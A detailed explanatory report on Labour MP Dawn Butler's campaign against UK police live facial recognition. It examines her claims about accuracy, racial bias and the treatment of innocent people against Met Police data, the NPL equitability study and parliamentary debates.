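# Dawn Butler's campaign against police live facial recognition in the UK

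## What Butler has asked for, and how live facial recognition works

Dawn Butler is the Labour MP for Brent East, in north-west London. She was a junior minister for youth engagement in Gordon Brown's government, once worked as a coder, and in 2023 sat on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. She is among the MPs who object to how British police use live facial recognition (LFR). Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software immediately compares them with a police watchlist. Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using LFR in March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, and the government plans a national rollout.

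Butler made her main interventions within eighteen months. On 24 May 2023 she questioned Lindsey Chiswick, director of intelligence at the Metropolitan Police (the Met), at a committee hearing on the governance of AI. On 29 June she warned the Commons about "automating discrimination". On 6 October she was one of 65 parliamentarians who jointly called for an immediate stop to LFR. On 13 November 2024 she spoke in a debate on police facial recognition in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber.

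Her latest known statement on police LFR dates from that debate. The three newest entries in Parallel Parliament's *44 Dawn Butler debates involving the Home Office* (2026), compiled from the parliamentary record, concern phone theft, knife crime and the online exploitation of women. A 2026 early day motion, a formal statement that MPs can sign but seldom debate, calls on the government to halt the LFR rollout and introduce primary legislation. The UK Parliament website showed five signatures, but it is unconfirmed whether Butler's is one of them.

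### From watchlist to deletion

Before a deployment, officers must state why, where and when they want to use LFR. They then build a watchlist for that deployment, which is the set of face images the system will compare with passers-by. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Chiswick explained that Met staff choose crime types that fit the location and add people wanted for those crimes who are likely to be in the area. At the time, the lists held 8,000 or 9,000 faces, with just over 10,000 for the coronation of Charles III. Watchlists mainly contain people wanted by the police or the courts, but a Home Office factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), also allows for missing or vulnerable people and anyone who poses a risk to themselves or others. A watchlist can therefore include people who are not wanted for a crime, which matters to Butler's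 argument about innocence.

The cameras are usually mounted on a police van. The College of Policing's national guidance, *Live facial recognition* (2022), covers only overt use, so police put up signs. Butler objected at the hearing that by the time anyone reaches a sign, the camera has already captured their face. Chiswick replied that the signs are placed ahead of the camera's short field of view and that people are free to turn back.

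In 2023 Chiswick also assured the committee that the system was a closed loop, in which van cameras fed computers in the van and the city's CCTV was not used. She said that joining up the cameras was probably possible, but that the law constrained the Met. The hardware has since spread beyond vans. The Met began using fixed LFR cameras in south London in October 2025, and Foot (2026) reported in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* that the force planned to put dozens more on street furniture in central London, with staff monitoring them remotely.

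When someone walks into view, the software finds the face in the frame, converts its features into a numerical template and scores how closely that template resembles each one on the watchlist. Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the government-funded measurement institute that tested the Met's algorithm, told the committee that AI techniques pick out the features that work best for comparing faces. The Met buys its algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, and according to Chiswick it does not keep learning from the faces it scans in the street.

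The police set a threshold, a number between 0 and 1 that a comparison's score must reach to produce an alert. The Home Office's illustrated guide, also called *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), explains that a lower threshold catches more of the people police want but also produces more false alerts, while a higher one does the reverse.

On 8 January 2026 the Met used LFR for just under five hours on the High Street in Harlesden, in the borough of Brent. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) gives a watchlist of 16,846 images, a threshold of 0.64, an estimated 5,940 faces seen and two alerts. If the software checked every face against every image, it made about 100 million comparisons. The length of the watchlist matters as well as the threshold, because each extra image gives every passer-by another chance of resembling someone on the list. An error rate for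 LFR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the watchlist.

An alert means only that a scanned face resembles one on the watchlist. A nearby officer receives both pictures on a phone, compares them, and decides whether to stop the person. Chiswick stressed that the officer does not have to act, and that a stop begins with a conversation. If the person is not the one on the watchlist, the Met counts the alert as false. Both alerts in Harlesden were correct; one led to an arrest and the other to no action.

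Butler first asked at the hearing whether the Met had deleted everything it collected at the coronation. Chiswick answered that the Met does "not collect data" on an LFR deployment. The system blurs and immediately deletes any face that matches nothing, so officers in the van cannot see it. It can keep a match for 31 days, or longer if a court needs it, and the Met deletes the watchlist within 24 hours. Chiswick's phrase "not collect data" slightly overstates the case, because the software has to measure a face before it can discard it, and the Home Office guide refers to deleting people's "biometric data". The system briefly compared everyone who walked down the High Street that day against the watchlist, and much of the dispute is about whether that brief comparison matters.

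### Two other uses of the same technology

Police also use facial recognition in two ways that Butler's demands mostly do not cover. In retrospective facial recognition, investigators search after an event by comparing a stored image, perhaps from a doorbell or bus camera, with a police image database, usually the custody photographs on the Police National Database. The software returns the closest faces and a trained operator looks through them. Every force in England and Wales uses it.

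In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer uses a phone app to photograph and identify someone they are already dealing with. South Wales and Gwent police adopted it first. In November 2026 the Met announced a trial with 100 officers, and Big Brother Watch (2026), the British civil liberties group behind the October 2023 call, objected.

The methods differ in who gets scanned. A retrospective search uses an image connected with an incident, the phone app is used on a person an officer has met, and LFR scans whoever passes the camera. According to POST, police in England and Wales ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024 and scanned 4.6 million faces live, although only a minority of forces used LFR.

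### The two demands of 2023

Butler's speech of 29 June 2023 was about AI and data rights in general, with facial recognition as one example. LBC's *Dawn Butler* (2023) carried the Press Association's account. She granted that AI had "huge benefits", but complained that companies would not say where their data came from and that some, as she understood it, had scraped it from sites such as Reddit. She warned of "automating discrimination", in which people get used to accepting a system's output and those whom society already marginalises are marginalised further. Butler said other countries were outlawing some uses of facial recognition and Britain was starting to look like an outlier, and she asked for "new legally binding regulations".

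Paul Scully, the technology minister, rejected Butler's charge that the government was letting AI "off the leash". The government's white paper left existing regulators to apply broad principles in their own sectors, and he argued that this flexibility would keep the rules up to date. His reported reply does not address facial recognition.

The October demand was much blunter. It came in the week of the Conservative Party conference, where the policing minister, Chris Philp, had floated a plan to let police search the country's 45 million passport photographs with facial recognition. Big Brother Watch's *65 parliamentarians call for “immediate stop” to live facial recognition surveillance* put the plan near the top of its press release and gave bicycle theft and shoplifting as the sort of crime it would cover. Oddly, this was a plan for retrospective searching, and the joint statement mentions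 neither passports nor Philp. It concerns live use only, by private companies as well as police. The passport plan gave the call its news value more than its content. (POST notes that in 2024 it emerged that forces had been running facial recognition searches on the passport database.)

The signatories were 38 MPs, 27 peers, and 31 rights and race equality organisations. David Davis, the Conservative former Brexit secretary, headed the list. It also included Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, Caroline Lucas of the Greens, Joanna Cherry of the Scottish National Party, and Diane Abbott and John McDonnell from Labour. The organisations included Liberty, Amnesty International and the Runnymede Trust. Butler was the twenty-third MP on the list. The press release did not include her among the names at the top, and neither of the news agency reports published that day mentions her.

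It is a short statement, and candid about its own divisions. The signatories say that they "hold differing views", and they list the objections that one or another of them holds:

- incompatibility with human rights
- possible discriminatory impact
- a lack of safeguards
- a lack of evidence
- no proven case that LFR is necessary or proportionate
- an insufficient legal basis
- no consideration by Parliament
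- no democratic mandate

All of these views, they continue, lead to one conclusion, that police and companies should "immediately stop using live facial recognition for public surveillance".

The statement works as a coalition document because each objection, if sound, is a reason not to use LFR today. It would work much less well as a plan for what happens after a stop. An Act of Parliament could supply a legal basis, safeguards and a mandate, and better testing might address concerns about discrimination. But a signatory who thinks scanning crowds is incompatible with human rights in any form would want the stop to last whatever Parliament passed. The statement sets no end date and no condition for starting again, so the signatories did not have to agree on whether police could ever resume using LFR.

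The Home Office replied the same week. Freeman (2023), in *MPs join campaign group’s call for facial recognition ban*, quoted a spokesperson who said that facial recognition had "a sound legal basis that has been confirmed by the courts" and had helped catch many serious criminals. The reply addressed one objection from the list and cited a benefit, but did not address discrimination, safeguards or the absence of any vote in Parliament. The claim about the courts also put the government's legal position favourably, since the leading judgment, the Court of Appeal's 2020 *Bridges* ruling, had gone against South Wales Police. That week's coverage includes no police reply to the call.

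### A stop, a ban or regulation

Journalists described the signatories' demand differently. The headline on Freeman's report uses the word "ban", while Coulter (2023), in *British lawmakers call for pause in live facial recognition surveillance*, describes the same text as a call for a "pause". A ban would end police use of LFR permanently, a stop would end it now but leave open whether it could resume, and regulation would let police continue within legal limits. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, called LFR "dangerously authoritarian", but she asked for a stop, scrutiny and debate "before we introduce" it, which is closer to Coulter's reading.

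By the Westminster Hall debate of November 2024, Butler was asking for regulation. Big Brother Watch's *MPs debate police use of facial recognition for the first time* (2024) reports 15 speakers, one of whom, the Liberal Democrat Bobby Dean, asked for an immediate halt. Butler did not repeat that demand. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Facial Recognition* (2024), she imagined an officer who gets few hits at a threshold of 0.6 and lowers it to 0.5 to get more, misidentifying more people as a result. She concluded that "there should be regulation around this issue". She also opposed giving the Met any additional powers while it was in special measures, the inspectorate's regime for failing forces. She told MPs "I love technology" and compared herself to the friend on a night out who enjoys the music but stays sober to get everyone home.

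She also pointed to the European Union. In October 2023 campaigners could cite a blanket ban that the European Parliament had endorsed, but a year later Butler was describing rules that permit LFR with a judge's prior authorisation, in cases such as a search for a missing person. She said Britain needed to consider something similar, though she did not propose it outright. Such rules would restrict the police severely. A morning deployment on a high street with almost 17,000 faces on the watchlist, which the Met's log classes simply as "crime hotspot", would be very hard to fit within them.

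Sir John Whittingdale, the Conservative who had secured the debate, wanted legislation for nearly the opposite reason. He thought there was clear evidence that LFR helps police find people wanted for serious offences, but he was troubled that no law clearly says how they may use it. He read out Liberty's view that legislation could not fix the human rights problems or the discrimination built into the technology, and that "the only solution is to ban it", but he disagreed. Philp, by then in opposition, saw some merit in clearer national rules but would not go as far as Europe, and urged the minister not to halt LFR in the meantime.

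Butler's position is somewhere between Liberty's in 2024 and Whittingdale's. Her 2023 signature on the call for a stop is compatible with her 2024 speech, since one can want police to stop until a law exists and then want that law to be strict. She had also asked for binding regulation before she signed the call. Her emphasis did soften between the signature and the speech, though. She does not object to police using data as such. In the October 2025 debate on knife crime, she credited data-led and intelligence-led methods with raising the success rate of stop and search from 10% to 25% in a year.

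Liberty has since moved towards the same position. In May 2026 Liberty (2026) welcomed the government's commitment to a dedicated legal framework as something it had "long been calling for". That claim is hard to reconcile with the words Whittingdale read out. A month later its director, Akiko Hart, said the Met should pause its use of LFR until the framework was in place. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office promises a specific law, a watchdog and a statutory code of practice, alongside £11 million to triple the number of LFR vans.

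## Her argument that the system misidentifies Black people and women

At the committee hearing in May 2023, Butler asked Lindsey Chiswick whether it was correct that 81% of the people flagged by LFR were innocent. Chiswick said she did not recognise the figure. The Met had run six deployments that year, counting each of the three vans at the coronation separately, and they had produced four true alerts and no false ones. Butler again referred to "a system that is 81% incorrect" and then asked, according to the transcript published by the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, "Isn't it a question how you measure it?" The figures differed partly because they were measured differently and partly because Butler's was more than four years old.

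### Where the 81% and the 89% come from

The 81% comes from the Met's early trials. Fussey and Murray (2019) watched six deployments between June 2018 and February 2019 for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*. The software gave 42 alerts that they could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and lost another four people in the crowd. They stopped the remaining 22, and identity checks showed that eight were correct matches and 14 were not.

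Fussey and Murray could confirm that eight of the system's 42 alerts were correct, or 19%, and the other 81% made the headlines. Davies (2019) reported that 81% of the suspects flagged "were innocent", and Butler used the figure in that form. But nobody checked 20 of the 42 people, and Fussey and Murray warn against concluding that the software was right only eight times, since eight is just the number they could confirm. The share of alerts that were false was between a third and 81%. Among the people officers stopped, it was 64%, which is still high.

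Chiswick's evidence was more recent but even more limited. If one alert in five were false, four alerts would all be correct about 41% of the time. Her four correct alerts are good evidence only that the system was no longer wrong 81% of the time.

The 89% figure appeared the day before the hearing, in Big Brother Watch's *New report says Government should “urgently stop live facial recognition”* (2023). It covers every match by the Met and South Wales Police since they introduced the technology. The announcement gives no counts, but early South Wales deployments probably account for most of the matches. ITPro's *Facial recognition technology is "dangerously inaccurate"* put the South Wales error share at 91%, with 2,400 people misidentified, which implies some 2,600 matches. The Met's ten trials up to 2019 produced 150 matches. A cumulative error rate falls slowly however much the software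 improves, and Big Brother Watch acknowledged that accuracy was improving.

### One deployment, two error rates

Suppose the cameras scan 60,000 faces and give 50 alerts, 10 of them false. The police can correctly say that the system wrongly flags one face in 6,000, because they divide the false alerts by the number of faces scanned. Campaigners, who divide by the number of alerts, can also correctly say that one alert in five is false.

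If another 60,000 people walked past the same cameras and none of them were on the watchlist, the software would again make ten mistakes. Its error rate would still be one in 6,000 faces scanned, but every alert would be false. Something close to this happened to the British Transport Police in 2026. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that the force scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones. The error rate was about one in 330,000 per face scanned, but 100% per alert.

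The first measure shows how likely the cameras are to flag a shopper by mistake, and the second shows how far an officer can trust an alert. Butler is concerned about people the police wrongly single out, so the share of alerts that are false is a reasonable measure for her to use. But that share depends heavily on how many wanted people happen to walk by, so it is a poor guide to whether one algorithm is better than another. In August 2025 Biometric Update's *Clandestine facial recognition searches of civil databases by UK police surge* put the Met's record at about one false alert per 33,000 scans, or about one in every 40 alerts.

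The share of alerts counted as false depends on the definition used, and the 42 alerts in the Met's trials can yield 38%, 64% or 81%. Researchers who evaluated the South Wales trials counted an alert as false if the human operators rejected it. Fussey and Murray point out that this definition gives 38% for the Met's trials.

### "4,500 times less likely"

In the Westminster Hall debate of November 2024, Butler intervened during Chris Philp's speech to say that "something like 0.5% of scans" still misidentified somebody, adding that she could not remember the statistic. According to the Parallel Parliament transcript, Philp replied that the system's error rate was about one in 6,000. He said that about 70% of ordinary stops and searches find nothing, so LFR was 4,500 times less likely to lead to an inappropriate stop.

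The arithmetic works if 75% of searches fail, since three quarters of 6,000 is 4,500. But the 75% is a share of people whom officers stopped, while the one in 6,000 is a share of people who walked past a camera, almost none of whom were ever going to be stopped. Dividing fruitless searches by everyone an officer passes on patrol would make stop and search look very accurate too. Philp made the error explicit when he described the accuracy standard as one error in every 1,000 people "stopped".

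It is fairer to compare outcomes for the people officers stop. In the critical report *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026), a Green member of the London Assembly, counts 1,130 people arrested because of LFR in 2025 and 925 stopped with no further action. Police took no further action in 45% of those two groups combined, compared with Philp's figure of 70% for stop and search. LFR does better on this measure, since the rate for stop and search is about one and a half times as high.

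That comparison makes LFR look worse than it is, because police have often stopped the right person even when they take no further action. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, for instance, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders to check whether they were complying with court conditions and found three in breach. If a wrongful stop means stopping the wrong person, the Met recorded six in the year to September 2025, or roughly three for every 1,000 stops. Stop and search has no equivalent figure, since officers are usually looking for a knife or drugs rather than a named person. Philp was right that LFR stops compare well with stop and search, but no like-for-like comparison produces the multiple he claimed.

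Butler's figure of 0.5% was much less accurate. At that rate, three million scans would produce 15,000 false alerts, but the Met has since reported ten. According to South West Londoner, 0.56% of alerts in the Met's deployment records for 2025 were false, which is close to Butler's figure. But that is a share of alerts rather than scans, and it comes from the year after she spoke.

### What the 2023 test found

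Neither measure shows whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. The main evidence on that is a test the NPL ran for the Met and South Wales Police, reported in Mansfield (2023), *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. The NPL recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies for film extras, with police cadets to supply the under-18s. They walked past the cameras about 4,000 times at five real deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The police watchlists did not include them. The NPL saved the video and later ran it through the same NEC software against a much longer list of about 178,000 custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. It used the longer list because a normal one would have produced too few errors to study. It did not test officers' judgement.

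The software can miss someone who is on the police watchlist or flag someone who is not. In her argument, Butler tends not to distinguish between these errors.

The software recognised 89% of people at a threshold of 0.6. The rate was 90% for men and 87% for women; by ethnicity, it was 91% for Asian people, 89% for White people and 86% for Black people. Black women had the lowest rate of any group, at 83%. If there were no real difference between Black women and everyone else, chance would produce a gap at least this large 5.1% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Butler told MPs in 2024 that the system "does not identify very well black women's faces, especially, and black and Asian people". The result for Black women supports this only weakly, and Asian people had the highest recognition rate of the three ethnic groups. Missed faces are also an odd complaint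 for a civil liberties campaign, because they mean that wanted people are not stopped.

False alerts are the errors that lead to wrongful stops. The table gives results at the software's default settings for finding faces, while the 89% above comes from adjusted settings, which found more faces. The last three columns count people, some of whom the system flagged more than once.

| Threshold | Wanted faces recognised | Walk-throughs giving a false alert | Asian people wrongly flagged | Black people wrongly flagged | White people wrongly flagged |
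|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

White people made 45% of the walk-throughs and Black people 29%. At a threshold of 0.56, the software wrongly flagged 22 Black people and three White people, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. It wrongly flagged 16 women and 17 men. The test therefore supports Butler's claim about Black people at low thresholds, but does not support the idea that LFR wrongly flags women more often than men.

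At 0.6 and above, Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance and judged the system equitable. Ministers and police have relied on this finding since, but it is weaker than it sounds because there were so few errors. At 0.6 the software wrongly flagged six people, four Black and two Asian. This is the same pattern as at lower thresholds, though six cases are too few to rule out chance. Under the study's criteria, a difference that is not statistically significant counts as equitable, so a system that makes very few errors will tend to pass whether or not they are evenly spread. Mansfield told the committee, "You could never show that there is no bias."

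The criteria still have a sensible basis, because unevenly distributed false alerts harm few people if almost nobody gets one. Mansfield estimated that with a more typical Met watchlist of 10,000 images, the software would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 6,000 at a threshold of 0.6, the same figure Philp later quoted. The estimate was one in 4,300 for Black men and one in 4,700 for Black women, but below one in 10,000 for White people of either sex. At 0.56, the estimates rise to one in 1,000 for Black men and one in 920 for Black women, compared with one in 5,800 for White men.

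A watchlist with more faces from one group will tend to give more false alerts on passers-by from that group, so its make-up matters as well as its length. Butler had asked Chiswick for a demographic breakdown of the Met's watchlists. Chiswick said the Met had none and saw no policing purpose in compiling one. Butler linked her question to racial disparity in stop and search, but a breakdown would also have helped in assessing the risk of false alerts for each group.

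### Lower thresholds and sharper eyes

Butler's scenario of an officer lowering the threshold to get more hits is a fair reading of the incentives. When the threshold was lowered from 0.60 to 0.56, the test software recognised 94% of wanted faces instead of 85%, but gave more than four times as many false alerts. An officer who wants arrests sees the extra matches straight away. Mansfield recommended 0.6 or above "where operationally possible", but, as Sir John Whittingdale agreed in the debate, the police did not have to follow that advice.

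The Met has used a lower threshold before. According to National Technology News' *Police live facial recognition*, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre in Cambridge, welcomed the 2023 results but warned that the trials of 2016 to 2019 had used a threshold of 0.55. Those trials used older software, so the scores may not be strictly comparable. More recently the Met has raised the threshold, using 0.64 in Harlesden, a setting at which Mansfield's test gave no false alerts. The risk Butler describes is real, but there is no sign that the Met is now doing what she fears.

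She also claimed in that speech that a police "super-spotter", an officer with an unusual gift for recognising faces, is more accurate than LFR even at 0.6. She cited no source. The Met's trials offer some evidence about ordinary officers. They stopped 22 people after judging an alert credible, and 14 were the wrong person. Fussey and Murray called human judgement of the matches "extremely unreliable". These were hard cases, because the software had already picked out lookalikes, and the officers were not chosen for their skill at recognising faces. But the result weakens both Butler's claim and the official reassurance that an officer always checks.

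Someone gifted at recognising faces might well compare two photographs more accurately than the software. But the software checks faces against a whole watchlist, and nobody could memorise one as long as Harlesden's.

### Ten false alerts in three million

The Met's first annual report on LFR covers September 2024 to September 2025. According to the force's own summary in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the cameras scanned more than three million faces, gave ten false alerts and led to 962 arrests. Officers arrested none of the ten people misidentified; they did not stop four of them, and spoke to each of the other six for under five minutes. These figures exclude Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who was stopped after the system misidentified him in February 2024, before the reporting period began. The commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, later cited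 12 false alerts from over three million faces "last year", apparently for a slightly different period.

This is far better than the 2023 test suggested. At one error in 6,000, three million scans would have produced about 500 false alerts, and the Met's watchlists have grown since then. Higher thresholds probably explain much of the difference. The share of alerts that are false has also fallen, from 87.5% in 2020, when the Met deployed LFR only three times, to 0.56% in 2025, so Butler's 81% figure is out of date.

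However, eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which Big Brother Watch (2025) called disturbing. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the Met responded that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

The second part of that answer is doubtful. How surprising eight out of ten is depends on what share of the people scanned were Black, and nobody has an exact figure because the system deletes their faces. Chance alone would produce eight or more about one time in 18 if half were Black, and about one time in 600 if 30% were. Garbett found that the Met uses LFR disproportionately in areas with more Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity residents than the London average, which would raise the expected number, but half seems too high. The Met may have used another baseline, such as the make-up of its watchlists.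 That might help explain the imbalance, but the imbalance among passers-by would remain.

The absolute risk is still tiny. Assuming 30% of those scanned were Black, the cameras wrongly flagged about one in 110,000 Black passers-by and one in a million other people. This ninefold disparity is a serious finding about the software or the watchlists, but it involved eight people in a year, in a city of nine million. Butler's argument about discrimination now has better support than her argument about accuracy, but it concerns far fewer people than her figures implied.

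The Met also reported only one false alert from almost half a million faces scanned during its six-month pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon. Statewatch's *England* (2026) noted that the force had not released the full evaluation but had promised information on the pilot in its next annual report, due around October 2026. Statewatch opposes most police use of facial recognition, but it conceded that objections based on inaccuracy were likely to become "increasingly unconvincing" as the technology improved.

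Evidence from other forces is less complete. Essex Police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests. These figures show how rarely a scan leads to an arrest, but not how often the alerts were wrong. Whittingdale told MPs in 2024 that the chief constable had reported a single false positive. Results for NEC's software also do not necessarily apply to other products. Science & Technology in Policing's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* reports that the NPL has since tested a second live algorithm using the 2023 method and data.

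### The biased algorithm was a different one

The starkest official finding of bias came on 4 December 2025 and concerned retrospective searches of the Police National Database rather than LFR. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) had tested Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan, the software behind those searches. Liberty told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that at certain settings the police software was 100 times more likely to produce a false match for an Asian face than for a White one. The committee repeated the figure in a letter to the home secretary, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). The bias also extended to sex. Pete Fussey, who had studied the Met's live trials, asked in Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

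Two and a half years earlier, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) had reported "no demographic performance variation" in retrospective searches. That was true of what the 2023 test measured, since NEC's software always ranked the right person first when they were in the database. But a person who is not in the database can still resemble someone who is, and when Mansfield looked at the highest-scoring wrong comparisons in that test, most also involved Black people.

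This evidence supports Butler's broader warning about automated discrimination, but it doesn't show that the Met's live cameras are biased. The lobbying that Liberty Investigates reported also makes her concern about officers controlling the threshold seem more plausible. In *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the Home Office accepted that the bias existed, said police were confident that training and established procedures protected the public from it, and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

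The government had already bought a replacement from another supplier, Idemia. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told MPs in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025) that independent tests showed the new system "can be used with no statistically significant bias" and that operational testing would begin early in 2026.

In March 2026 the joint committee questioned the word "can", asking whether the police had to keep to the unbiased settings or could choose others. It also asked whether forces outside the pilot were still using the old algorithm, and how many people the police had arrested after a mistaken facial recognition match. Police chiefs' documents from November 2025 recorded no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. By February 2026 the Guardian had reported that a facial recognition error led police to arrest an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away.

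## Her argument that it treats innocent people as suspects

Butler began her Westminster Hall speech in November 2024 by objecting that LFR would check thousands of people whom the police have no reason to suspect, even if it never misidentified anyone. She said the cameras scan everyone in view, an alert leads to a stop, and the person stopped must then show that they are not the one the police want. According to the Parallel Parliament transcript, she described this as people having to prove their innocence once "the machine says an individual is guilty".

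Philp intervened at once to say that an alert gives the police a reason to stop someone and check their identity, but is not evidence that could secure a conviction. He thought this was no different from an officer stopping someone who seems suspicious. Butler then asked what counts as reasonable suspicion, how the police had arrived at it, and who goes on the watchlists.

Philp is right about trials. The prosecution still has to prove its case, and an alert means only that two faces look alike, so "guilty" was the wrong word. His argument is weaker when applied to the stop itself. Under the Met's current policy, which dates from September 2024 and is quoted at length in Holgate and Farbey (2026), *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, an alert should not by itself be sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, and officers should make further enquiries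 first. The policy also sets a "general expectation" that they will approach the person. The easiest further enquiry is to ask that person who they are. Garbett points out that nobody has a statutory duty to carry identification, but someone who has none, or refuses to show it, leaves the officer's question unanswered. The practical burden during a stop can therefore shift to the person stopped, although the legal burden of proof does not change.

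Garbett takes the argument further by describing the presumption of innocence as a principle that the police should not spy on people they do not suspect. She compares walking past the cameras to standing in an identity parade. This is really an argument about privacy, and the courts have given it little weight. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal called the effect on a person who is scanned but not stopped negligible, and said that it did not become weightier because many others were scanned too. That view is reasonable for one walk past a van, but harder to apply to someone who passes the same fixed cameras every day.

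### Two people who had to prove who they were

At the 2023 committee hearing, Butler asked Chiswick about a person the Met had wrongly stopped near Oxford Circus in January 2022. Butler said the person showed identification, but officers still carried out biometric checks before letting them go. She described the police response as "Prove it to us again." Chiswick did not have the details with her and offered to send them.

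Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial recognition in Westminster* reports that the cameras scanned 12,120 people that day and gave 11 alerts, one of which the Met counted as false. Officers stopped seven people and arrested four. Silkie Carlo, who was there, said that four or five officers surrounded a misidentified Black boy and took his fingerprints. Since the Met recorded only one false alert, he is almost certainly the person Butler meant. Carlo also saw a stop that she blamed on out-of-date police data. If the software recognised that person correctly, the mistake would not show up in any false-alert rate.

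Shaun Thompson's case is better documented. On 23 February 2024, police stopped him near London Bridge station on his way home from a shift with Street Fathers, a volunteer group that tries to keep young people away from violence. The software had matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly causing grievous bodily harm to Thompson himself.

According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* adds that they inspected him for scars and tattoos. They let him go after checking police records on his brother and seeing a photograph of his passport on his phone. Big Brother Watch says the stop lasted over 20 minutes, while Whittingdale and Garbett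 put it at 30. The Met later agreed to pay him a settlement, and he lost a separate challenge to its revised policy in April 2026.

Thompson's stop strongly supports Butler's argument. If the officers had presumed he was not the wanted man until they had better evidence, their own doubts should have counted in his favour. Fussey and Murray had noticed the same tendency in the Met's early trials and called it a "presumption to intervene". The Met told Computer Weekly in 2022 that it now trained officers before every deployment to make their own decisions.

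Both stops happened under an earlier policy, and more recent ones seem to have been milder. All of the Met's conversations after false alerts in the year to September 2025 lasted less than five minutes. Butler is right that the burden can shift onto innocent people, but this now happens to very few of them, and usually not for long.

A case in Brent went beyond a stop to a prosecution. GB News' *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach'* reports that officers handcuffed a man on Harlesden High Street after facial recognition linked him to a theft in February 2025. Magistrates acquitted him when it emerged that he had been running an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting ten miles away. It is unclear whether the error came from live or retrospective facial recognition. The court applied the ordinary burden of proof, as Philp said courts would, but an innocent man still went through a prosecution.

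### Who is on the watchlist

"Anybody in this room could be put on a watchlist," Butler told Philp. The Met's policy is narrower than that, though it does reach well beyond suspects. In a crime hotspot, the list can include:

- people suspected of the types of offence common in that area
- people suspected of serious crime anywhere
- people wanted by the courts
- people under certain court orders, and offenders under multi-agency supervision

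For security operations at public events or important infrastructure, the police can add anyone with a conviction or caution under the terrorism laws to a watchlist. They can also look for missing people, vulnerable people who need help and victims of serious crime if specific intelligence suggests that these people will be nearby. An MP could therefore be on a watchlist without having done anything wrong, but only in fairly unusual circumstances.

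Butler mentioned people with mental health problems in particular. Chiswick had told the committee that the coronation list included "fixated individuals" who the police knew would attend and might do harm. More benign uses, such as finding missing people, seem to be rare. Officers told Garbett in 2026 that the Met's lists contained no missing people. The lists do include an average of 105 under-18s each, according to figures that Liberty Investigates obtained.

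Butler also said that the Met had "hundreds of thousands of people on its system who should not be there". She gave no source for this, but watchlist images come mainly from custody photographs, and in 2012 the High Court ruled that the Met was keeping those photographs unlawfully because it treated people who were never convicted the same as people who were. However, the police only put someone from the archive on a watchlist if they are looking for them. The out-of-date record at Oxford Circus is better evidence for her concern.

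The watchlists have grown quickly. The Oxford Circus list had 9,756 images. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission studied the 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025 and found that the lists averaged 15,537 images, more than the average of about 13,000 people scanned. Each deployment found about nine of the people on its list.

Holgate and Farbey reasoned that if police can lawfully use a list to find some people, adding others to it intrudes no further on the innocent. That is true of the scan itself, but it overlooks the greater risk of a wrongful stop when the list is longer. Their judgment records the NPL's estimate of one false alert per 6,000 people with a list of 10,000 images, and one per 60,000 with a list of 1,000.

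### What nobody can check after deletion

Butler repeated her request for a demographic breakdown of the watchlists several times. Chiswick replied that the Met does not consider demographic balance, because it chooses crime types rather than named individuals. She added that it would never compile a list made up 90% of any one group. Butler asked, "But if you do not measure it, how do you know?" Chiswick said she could not provide a breakdown because the Met had deleted the lists and had no lawful reason to keep them.

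Deletion protects people because the police cannot later look up who walked down a street, and there is one fewer copy of thousands of sensitive records. But once the watchlist is deleted, nobody outside the police can check whether everyone on it belonged there, or whether one ethnic group was heavily overrepresented.

This does not really explain the missing breakdown. The Met could count the people on a list by age, sex and ethnicity, keep the totals and delete the faces. The figure of 105 children per list shows that such counts are possible. Garbett notes that the Met later promised an annual report with a "demographic analysis" of its watchlists. That promise suggests Butler's request was reasonable.

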